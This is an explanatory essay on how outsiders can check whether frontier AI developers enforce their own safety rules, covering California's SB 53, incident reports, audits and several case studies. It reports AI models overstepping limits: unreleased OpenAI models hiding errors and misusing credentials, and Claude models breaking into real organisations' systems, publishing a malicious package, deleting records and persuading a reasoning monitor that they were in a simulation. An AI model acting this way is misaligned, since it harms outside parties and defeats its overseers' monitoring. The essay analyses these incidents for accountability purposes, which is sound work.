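# How outsiders can check that AI developers enforce their own rules

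## What a company means when it says a violation was handled internally

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write rules for themselves, their staff, their models and their customers. When somebody breaks a rule, the company usually investigates the violation, judges it and chooses the consequence itself, and the public hears, if anything, that the matter was handled internally. Full enforcement means finding the violation, judging it, imposing a consequence and correcting the cause. "Handled internally" can mean that the company did all four, or only that a manager spoke to someone and closed the file.

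### The rules developers write for themselves

The most formal of these rules is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025.

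In most frameworks, the developer names a capability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to particular protections if a model comes close to having it. The protections include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), limits on what the released model will help with, and sometimes a halt. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve mention accountability, though METR describes these provisions as intentions to set up oversight.

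These promises were voluntary at first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Such frameworks later became a basis for legislation, most clearly in California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This means a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company still decides most of what its framework promises.

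Developers have three other sets of rules besides the framework. Staff policies cover matters such as who may change a live product. Limits on models used for internal work cover which credentials a model may use and where it may send files. Usage policies restrict what customers may do with the product. Developers publish their usage policies but mostly keep the other two private, so an outsider often cannot compare the conduct with the rule.

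### Violations by the company, its staff, its models and its customers

A policy violation is a breach of the developer's own rules. Who committed it largely determines who holds the evidence and who would want it to disappear.

- By the company: a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI of releasing models without the risk ratings its own framework calls for, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.
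- By staff: an xAI employee altered the chatbot Grok in May 2025 so that it kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a change that xAI said broke its internal policies, as Newsday (2025) reported.
- By models: unreleased OpenAI models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation, as described by Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.
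- By customers: OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. Police allege that the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The company usually decides whether to label a violation as the act of an employee, a model or the company itself, so these labels are less firm than they look. xAI blamed the Grok episode on one employee's unauthorized change. But a single employee was able to make that change to a live product, so one could as fairly call it a violation by the company, or at least a gap in its controls. The same reasoning applies when a model misuses a credential, because somebody gave the model access.

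Violations by the company itself are the hardest to see from outside, because the company that breaks the rule is also the one that enforces it. Anthropic reported one of its own in 2026. Its blocking classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A customer using the ordinary product could not have noticed.

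### Why the bare statement carries little information

A statement is evidence of enforcement only so far as a company that enforced its rule is more likely to make it than a company that did not. In the notation of probability, with E for "the company enforced its rule" and S for the statement:

odds of E after hearing S = odds of E before × P(S | E) / P(S | not E)

The statement "we handled it internally" is weak evidence that a company enforced its rule, because companies that didn't would be almost as likely to say it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 companies that enforced the rule would issue the statement, as would 90 of every 100 that did not. The ratio of those rates is about 1.06, so a reader who was 50% confident that the company enforced the rule should become about 51% confident after reading the statement.

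A statement is stronger evidence of enforcement if it gives the date of discovery, the rule, the consequence and the repair in a form that somebody else can check. Perhaps 60 of 100 companies that enforce their rules would provide these details, compared with only 10 of 100 that don't. Enforcing companies would then be six times as likely to provide them, so confidence that the company enforces its rules would rise from 50% to 86%. Under the same assumptions, a statement without the details should lower confidence to about 31%, because enforcing companies would more often have supplied them. xAI's account of the Grok episode falls somewhere in between. The company named the type of change and promised reforms. It also said it had investigated thoroughly, but did not say what had happened to the personnel involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an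 'unauthorized modification'*.

California's SB 53 probably makes a company's claim that it handled a violation internally only slightly more likely to be true. The law forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class. It also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a phrase as vague as "handled internally" is very hard to prove false. The prohibition covers catastrophic risk and the safety framework, so a remark about a disciplined employee or a banned customer will usually fall outside it.

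Selection bias is also a problem. Users had posted Grok's answers before xAI explained them, and news of the Tumbler Ridge ban came out after the shooting. Outsiders can learn little from such cases about how the company treats violations that nobody outside has noticed. An embarrassing disclosure that no outsider forced, as Anthropic's seems to have been, deserves more weight.

### Which reasons for privacy are sound

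How much to read into missing details depends on whether the company had a good reason to leave them out.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold the names of staff and customers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that decisions about reporting users to the police have to weigh users' privacy against public safety. But privacy rarely justifies withholding whether the company imposed any consequence, or how many cases of a given type it decided in a year. The exception is when a team is so small that disclosing the sanction would identify the person.

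Security is the strongest reason to keep a violation internal while the weakness remains open. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. The reason weakens once the company fixes the fault, and a developer that still cites security a year later should be able to say what remains exposed.

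Trade secrets justify silence about training methods and model weights. They seldom justify silence about whether somebody broke a rule.

Outsiders should not accept legal exposure as a reason for withholding details of a violation. A company facing lawsuits has an obvious motive to admit nothing, but that motive is strongest where the conduct was worst. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it makes them publish when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. Fear of litigation and embarrassment are not on the list. The developer must also describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Even where no law applies, outsiders can ask the company which of those grounds it relies on.

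The sound reasons mostly limit who should see the record. They do not support a rule that nobody outside the company sees it.

### Where outside evidence comes from

Evidence beyond the company's bare word comes from incident reports, whistleblower channels and third-party attestation.

An incident report is an account of a violation or harmful event that somebody, usually the company, publishes or files with an authority. It can show that the company noticed the event, and it gives a dated version of the facts that others can compare with their own records. However, the company chooses what to include and cannot report what it failed to detect. In September 2026, OpenAI published six model incidents under what The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) called a new framework for reporting "misalignment", meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer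 intended. OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Readers cannot tell from the six published cases how many incidents OpenAI drew them from.

Mandatory reporting covers less than one might expect. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Grok episode would almost certainly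 not meet this definition.

A whistleblower channel lets staff report wrongdoing with protection from punishment. It is the best source for what the company left out, because the people who use it were present. But each person saw only part of the events and may have misread them, and outsiders can infer nothing from a lack of reports unless staff could have reported safely. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to give whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation. The law's specific protections cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

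Third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outside body on whether a claim is true. It can confirm things that outsiders could not see on their own, which is why aviation, nuclear power and finance all use some form of outside review. It covers only the claim put to the signer, the period examined and the records the company handed over, and Homewood and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can give people a false sense of security. Some developers have started to write outside review into their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on choosing reviewers and on their access. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, has had the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer.

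### Compliance, adequacy and effect

Evidence from any source may bear on any of three questions that companies tend to conflate in their statements. Compliance is whether the company followed its rule. Adequacy is whether the rule was good enough to control the risk. Effect is whether enforcement changed anything afterwards. The answers can differ widely, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

By OpenAI's account, it followed its own rules. O'Leary's letter says an automated system detected the account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. British Columbia disputes part of this account in a lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and company leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s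 chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI may not have followed its rules, because the people applying the threshold may have thought the case met it.

OpenAI more or less conceded that its response had been inadequate. It had since made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that under the new ones the company would refer the same account to the police. The ban also failed to keep the user out, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching repeat violators but found that account only after the suspect's name became public. Throughout this time, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it had banned the account for violating its policies.

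Compliance is the easiest of the three to check, but also the most easily overrated. Sometimes outsiders can check it using only published documents. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 provides for a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the documents accompanying OpenAI's next three model releases. OpenAI had assessed those models under an older framework, which according to the Midas Project does not cover loss of control. Anyone with a browser can repeat that comparison, but it can only establish what OpenAI published, not whether staff assigned tiers and kept them private.

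A weaker rule is also easier to comply with. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. An outsider therefore needs the version in force on the day of the violation, and should check whether the company changed the relevant passage shortly before or after. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

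### Who is asking, and what they can already demand

Some outsiders can compel far more than others. The table shows what each can compel under SB 53, as given in AGORA, and under ordinary contract and court procedure.

| Outsider | Can get now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California regulators | Critical incident reports, regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, records by subpoena | Incidents below the "critical" threshold, unless they investigate |
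| Customer | The safety framework, a transparency report with each new frontier model, anything the contract grants | No right to see how the company decided a particular violation |
| Journalist | The same published documents, and staff willing to talk | Incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests |
| Investor | The same published documents, and any information rights negotiated with the shares | SB 53 does not count lost share value as damage |
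| Injured party | Records that a court orders the company to produce | Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53 |

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The public can report critical safety incidents to the office too, but it is only required to review reports from developers.

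A regulator with subpoena power is in by far the strongest position to check. In late September 2026, California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry that includes a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Within seven weeks the state had sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Federal scrutiny may follow, since reports in September pointed to a wider Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

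Getting information takes injured parties longer, even when the injured party is a government. Weichel reported that OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge suspect's chat records, and the province sued in San Francisco in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where much of the evidence is. The chat records were still private when the province sued. They would show what information the reviewers had when they decided to ban the suspect but not call the police.

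## Breaking the statement into claims that can be checked

A company that says it handled a violation internally is making six claims, and some of them can be true while others are false. The table lists the record that would support each claim and who usually holds it.

| Claim | Record that would show it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows which rule somebody broke | The text of the rule on that day, with its edit history | Policy and legal staff; web archives, if the rule was public |
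| It found the breach at a known time, in a known way | The first alert, complaint or message, with its timestamp | Security or safety staff; the user or journalist who noticed |
| It searched for other breaches | The systems, dates and search terms covered, and the number of hits | The investigators |
| Somebody decided the case and imposed a consequence | The case file, plus pay, employment or access records | Personnel and legal staff; the person punished |
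| It changed something to prevent a repeat | The version history of the code, prompt or permissions | Engineers |
| The change worked | Test results and later violation counts | Safety or audit staff; outsiders who can probe the product |

The company holds the best records for checking nearly every claim. An outsider therefore has to ask for those records, or for a statement from someone independent who has seen them.

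### The questions US prosecutors ask

US prosecutors face much the same problem when they decide how to treat a company involved in a crime. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they can ask about the company's compliance programme, meaning its internal system for preventing, finding and punishing misconduct. The answers affect whether prosecutors bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether the company has to accept a monitor. According to *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), the department first published the list in 2017.

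Prosecutors first ask whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough staff and authority, and whether it works in practice. Their more detailed questions are specific enough for outsiders to use. Who took part in the disciplinary decision? Did the company treat similar cases differently, and if so, why? Did it hold managers accountable for misconduct under their supervision? Did earlier audits or complaints point to the problem, and if so, why did the company miss those signs?

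The department's prosecutors judge the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and again when they decide on charges, so later improvements do not cancel out earlier faults. Misconduct alone does not show that a programme failed. If the company caught the problem early enough to fix and report it, prosecutors should count that as a strong sign that the programme worked. Outsiders would do well to copy this approach, because treating every disclosed violation as a failure gives companies a reason to disclose fewer.

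The prosecutors' approach fits AI developers imperfectly. Prosecutors start from a possible crime, whereas many violations at a developer break only the company's own rules. Prosecutors can compel a company to produce documents, while a customer or journalist can only ask for them. The department also says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula, so a company cannot pass just by answering each one.

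In December 2026 the department applied the approach to AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors a memo telling them to assess whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what people instructed, decided and did around an AI system, and of what the system did. The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), it warns that technical permissions and an instruction to follow the law do not by themselves make a programme effective. By the same reasoning, a developer that responds to a violation by adding a line to the model's instructions still has to show that the new line works.

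### The records that ought to exist

Outsiders mostly do not know which of these records a given developer keeps. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes which records developers should have. Internal audit is a team that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the assurance that AI developers now obtain covers company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

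They sort the evidence into four kinds:

- Structural records, such as policies, organization charts and board minutes, show what the company intended.
- Procedural records, such as system documentation, show whether a control could work as designed.
- Operational records, such as interviews and incident files, show what staff did in practice.
- Technical records, such as logs and model weights, show what the systems did.

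If a company answers a question about enforcement by sending its policy, it has only given evidence of what it intends to do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a huge data breach in 2017.

In some of the proposed tests, auditors would check the version history of training code for unauthorized or undocumented changes. They would compare cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does, to confirm that the company released the same model it tested for safety. They would also check board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections.

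Another of their tests is to look for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. This requires no technical access, because any outsider can ask a developer for an example. A company might have a good reason to withhold the details, but if it cannot point to any case after several years and many releases, the framework may never have constrained anything.

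Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see in-house auditors as grading their own company's work, since the auditors are still employees. They prefer to keep a chief auditor inside the company and bring in external specialists for particular reviews. Even then, the report goes to management and the board, and outsiders see it only if the company agrees to share it or an authority compels it to.

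### How each record can mislead

A company can decide after the fact which rule was broken. If it cites only "our values", nobody can test the conduct against them. Citing a narrow rule can also hide a serious breach. For example, if an engineer skipped a safety review to ship sooner, the file might record only a missing form. The outsider should ask for the rule's exact text, the date it took effect and the person responsible for applying it.

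A developer can easily make its response look faster by choosing a late discovery date, such as the day a manager opened a case rather than the day of the first automated alert or complaint. The choice can also matter legally, because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

Early evidence may also disappear before anyone looks for it. Gomez and colleagues wrote an illustrative audit finding in which routine deletion removed key data before the investigation began, and the remaining logs held too little of the conversation to reconstruct the incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Staff messages can disappear too, and the Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask about deletion settings and disappearing-message apps. Robinson reports that the December memo raises the same concern about zero data retention, under which a model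 provider does not store prompts and outputs. Customers may have good privacy reasons for wanting this, but it leaves less evidence to check after a violation.

The search for other breaches is probably the easiest part to do just for show. A company can truthfully say that it found no further cases after looking at one team, one week of logs or only the exact wording of the original violation. It is therefore useful to ask which systems and dates the search covered, how many hits it produced, and how many of those the investigators dismissed. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing bioweapon filters was informative partly because it gave a start month, an end month and a count of exchanges.

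A company's records can make its discipline look firmer than it was. The company could present a resignation that the employee had already planned as the result of its investigation, or punish a junior employee for a shortcut that a manager wanted. Prosecutors ask for the number and types of disciplinary actions for similar conduct, including warning letters and lost bonuses. They also ask whether the company used pretexts to restrict information and shield itself from whistleblowing or outside scrutiny. When a model or a customer breaks the rules, the evidence of enforcement is different, such as revoked credentials, a withdrawn model or a closed account.

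Version histories are harder to fake, because each entry has an author and a time and must fit with the entries around it. But a history can show that a developer really closed one way around a rule while another stays open. For example, requiring two people to approve each change achieves little if an administrator can still write directly to the live system. Auditors therefore judge whether a control is well designed separately from whether it operates as designed, and an outsider should ask for evidence of both.

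Six months without a repeat is weak evidence that the change worked, because it could also mean that nobody tried again or that the company stopped looking. It is more informative to attempt the forbidden action deliberately and record whether the control stops it.

### xAI's account of the changed Grok prompt

xAI's statement of May 2025 on Grok's "white genocide" replies was more specific than most, and it still left large gaps. The unauthorized change was to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a chatbot's behaviour, and it affected replies to dozens of posts on X, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

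xAI said the change broke its "internal policies and core values", in the text that VentureBeat reproduced, but named no particular policy. It gave two possible grounds. The first was procedural, because whoever made the change had circumvented the existing code review for prompts, as xAI put it in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The second was the content, because the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If only the procedure was wrong, the same instruction would have been acceptable with a colleague's approval.

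The statement gave the time of the change, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, but not when or how xAI noticed it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI then ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted its account. The deletions made checking harder than usual because xAI also owned X, so it controlled both the chatbot and the platform's record of the chatbot's posts. That left users' screenshots and outside archives as the independent evidence.

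xAI did not say what period or which systems its investigation covered, or whether it had turned up other unreviewed changes.

xAI gave the least detail about the person responsible. As Cheddar noted, it did not say who made the change. Newsday attributed the change to an employee, and xAI promised controls on employees, but its statement did not attribute the change to anyone. So an outsider could not tell how senior the person was, who judged the case or whether xAI punished anybody. xAI could have disclosed all three without naming anyone.

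xAI made three promises, which differ a good deal in how far outsiders could check them:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every prompt change, IT-Online reported. Anyone could see whether the files appeared and compare versions. Nobody outside could confirm that the published text was the text running on X, or that no other code was adding instructions.
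- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Verifying this requires xAI's change log and permission settings, and ideally a supervised attempt to make an unreviewed change.
- It would set up a monitoring team working around the clock. Outsiders could test this only indirectly, by timing how long the next bad episode lasted.

An earlier incident makes the promised checks look less reassuring. All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* reports that May was the second time xAI had publicly acknowledged an unauthorized change to Grok. In February 2025, Igor Babuschkin, then an engineering lead at xAI, said an employee had told Grok, without approval, to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Either xAI had no review process for prompts in February and introduced one that failed within three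 months, or it had a process that failed twice. In both cases, prosecutors would ask about a missed warning like the one in February.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The update was apparently xAI's own and not a rogue edit, so the incident does not prove that xAI broke its promise to review changes. It does suggest that the May repair addressed too narrow a cause. Requiring approval does little if reviewers don't foresee or test what a change will do. Sixteen hours is also a long time if xAI had a round-the-clock monitoring team by then.

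The promise to publish the prompts turned out to be the most useful. Readers could see on GitHub that xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and later removed it. But it is unclear from xAI's explanation about upstream code whether the published files contained everything that influenced the replies.

### How far each kind of evidence should move a reader

The odds formula that showed how little a bare statement is worth is a form of Bayes' rule, and it works for an outside review too. If *a* of every 100 enforcing companies would produce the evidence, and *b* of every 100 others, a reader who starts at 50% confidence should move to:

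a / (a + b)

The rates for the statement, the detailed report and the review are all invented, and the first two sets are the same as before. "Full access" means the reviewer chooses which staff to interview and which records to open, and publishes the conclusion without needing the company's approval.

| Evidence | Rate if the company enforced (a) | Rate if it did not (b) | Confidence afterwards |
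|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 95 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 51% |
| Dated, detailed report | 60 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 86% |
| Full-access outside review that supports the company | 80 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 95% |

The result depends mostly on *b*, how often a company that did not enforce its rule could produce the same evidence. A detailed report used to take a lot of work to fake, but a language model can now draft a consistent one in minutes. If 30 in 100 non-enforcing companies could produce a convincing report, instead of 10, the reader's confidence that the company enforced its rule should rise only to 67%. Details should therefore add to that confidence only where somebody can compare them with another record.

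The review is also the only item in the table that could give a clearly negative result. Under the same assumptions, a full-access review that did not support the company would lower confidence that it enforces its rules from 50% to 17%, because 20 in 100 companies that enforce their rules would get that result, compared with 96 in 100 companies that do not.

A second piece of evidence raises confidence less when it is not independent of the first. Suppose a detailed report has left a reader 86% confident that a company enforced its rule, which is odds of 6 to 1. If a supportive review by someone with full access is 20 times as likely when the company enforced its rule as when it didn't, that review would raise the odds to 120 to 1, or about 99%. A review based only on a file the company assembled would add less, because a company that could write a convincing false report could probably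 assemble a convincing file too. If 50% of such companies would pass the review, compared with 80% of honest ones, a supportive review is only 1.6 times as likely when the company enforced its rule, and confidence rises to about 91%.

These calculations treat enforcement as a single fact, but it requires all six claims to be true. If the claims were independent, a reader who is 90% confident of each should be only 53% confident of all six. They probably are not independent, because a company that investigates carelessly is likely to repair carelessly too. Depending on how the claims are correlated, the right figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

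It is therefore better to judge each claim separately. xAI's account of when the change was made and what it involved deserved a fair amount of belief, since users could compare it with what Grok had posted. xAI did not say in its statement whether it had punished anyone. A reader who had put the chance of that at 50% should have kept that estimate or lowered it a little, because a company that had disciplined somebody could easily have said so.

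## Reading the company's own incident report

An incident report is often the most detailed account of a violation that outsiders get, but the company that writes it has the most to lose from it. Readers who cannot check the facts can still look at how and how much the company searched, how long it took, and whether it told the people it harmed. They can also learn from the gaps it admits and the corrections it makes later. Anthropic's 2026 reports are good for practising this because the company revised its account several times within a few months.

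### Three break-ins during security tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using.

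Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

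Anthropic looked for such cases because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review two days later and had found all three break-ins by July 24. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed it for about three months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, gives the reason. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, the stored records of what instructions the model received in each run, what it wrote and what it did. This admission is probably more useful to an outsider than the incident count, because it means that until July a serious violation in an unsampled run could leave a complete record that nobody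 read.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing its report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic deserves credit for the report, because without it the public might never have heard of the intrusions. It deserves slightly less credit than if it had searched unprompted, since after July 21 customers and journalists were bound to ask every developer whether the same thing had happened there.

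### What the denominator counts

Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Readers could mistake that for the rate at which Claude misbehaves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of AISI's 43 runs. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate Anthropic found in its own search that summer.

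Both counts can be accurate. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whichever model was running and whether or not it had any reason to leave the practice network. AISI also counted a broader category of misconduct than break-ins. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, because both sets of runs lacked the cyber safeguards that ship with released products. To judge how readily a model breaks a rule, an outsider needs the number of runs in which it had both the opportunity and some reason to do so, because a company can make any problem look rare by adding runs in which nothing could have gone wrong.

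### The transcripts that the first search missed

The July denominator was also incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, partly because there were so many and partly to publish quickly. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

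No outsider could have spotted this mistake in July. Anthropic may well have searched exactly 141,006 runs, but it wrongly implied that these were all the runs worth searching. Readers therefore need to know how the company chose the runs as well as how many it searched.

Anthropic found the gap before METR had examined anything. Just putting together a file for someone else to read led it to notice what its own search had left out. This is a modest argument for outside reviews, even when the reviewer finds nothing new.

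Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity".

This is a far better search than the first, but the size of the number can mislead. What matters is how many serious incidents the search would miss. Suppose it misses a fraction *m* of them, each independently of the others. The chance of finding all four known incidents is then:

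(1 − m)^4

If the miss rate *m* is 50%, the search still has about a 6% chance of finding all four incidents. Finding all four therefore rules out, at the usual 95% standard, only miss rates above roughly 53%. Even that is generous, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents before it ran the search. Planting disguised test cases would have been a better check. If a search finds all of 59 planted cases, the same standard rules out miss rates above about 5%, provided that the planted cases resemble the real ones.

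Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's claim to be in a simulation was persuasive enough for the monitor to accept. The big search did catch that incident, but an AI reviewer that reads a misbehaving model's account of itself could miss others for the same reason.

Outsiders must still take Anthropic's word for almost everything about the search. They cannot count the transcripts, read the reviewing model's instructions or find out how many of the 9.2 million a person looked at.

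The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises a problem that applies beyond Anthropic. Legal duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it, and finding incidents is expensive. A developer that searches less will have less to report and will appear to have a better record. Counting published incidents is therefore a poor way to rank developers unless one also knows how hard each one searched.

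### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the main fault lay in the test set-up and not in how the models behaved. It based this largely on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed.

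By August 31, Anthropic was describing the incidents as both a security failure and an alignment problem, though it called the investigation preliminary. On September 9, it withdrew its original explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the models had shown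 biased reasoning by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

The cause of the incident determines what the developer has to fix. If the models had simply been misled, closing the internet connection would have solved most of the problem. But if they tend to explain away signs that they are doing harm, the developer also has to change how it trains them, and outsiders judging enforcement should ask for evidence that it has.

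Two other parts of the July account got worse:

- Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model, which stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. When the researchers reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic now thinks that the good outcome may have been luck.
- In July, Anthropic mentioned that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

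The revisions all went against the company. That is some evidence of candour, since a company that only wanted to look good could have left the July account alone, although Anthropic also knew that METR would be reading the transcripts. The revisions are also evidence that the first report was too favourable to Anthropic. Its basic facts, such as the dates and the 15 affected systems, have held up fairly well, but its reassuring interpretation held up for only about six weeks. When a developer publishes within days of discovering a violation, readers have more reason to trust its timeline of events than its interpretation of them.

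Outsiders can check some of the new diagnosis. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can see what evidence the model had and how it responded. Outsiders can't do this for the other break-ins, because Anthropic withheld those transcripts in July to protect the affected organizations. The experiments are also hard to repeat, because they require access to the same models without the usual safeguards and, in some cases, to the models' internal workings. Anthropic says the January break-in was no more severe than the others, but its assessment of that break-in was only preliminary.

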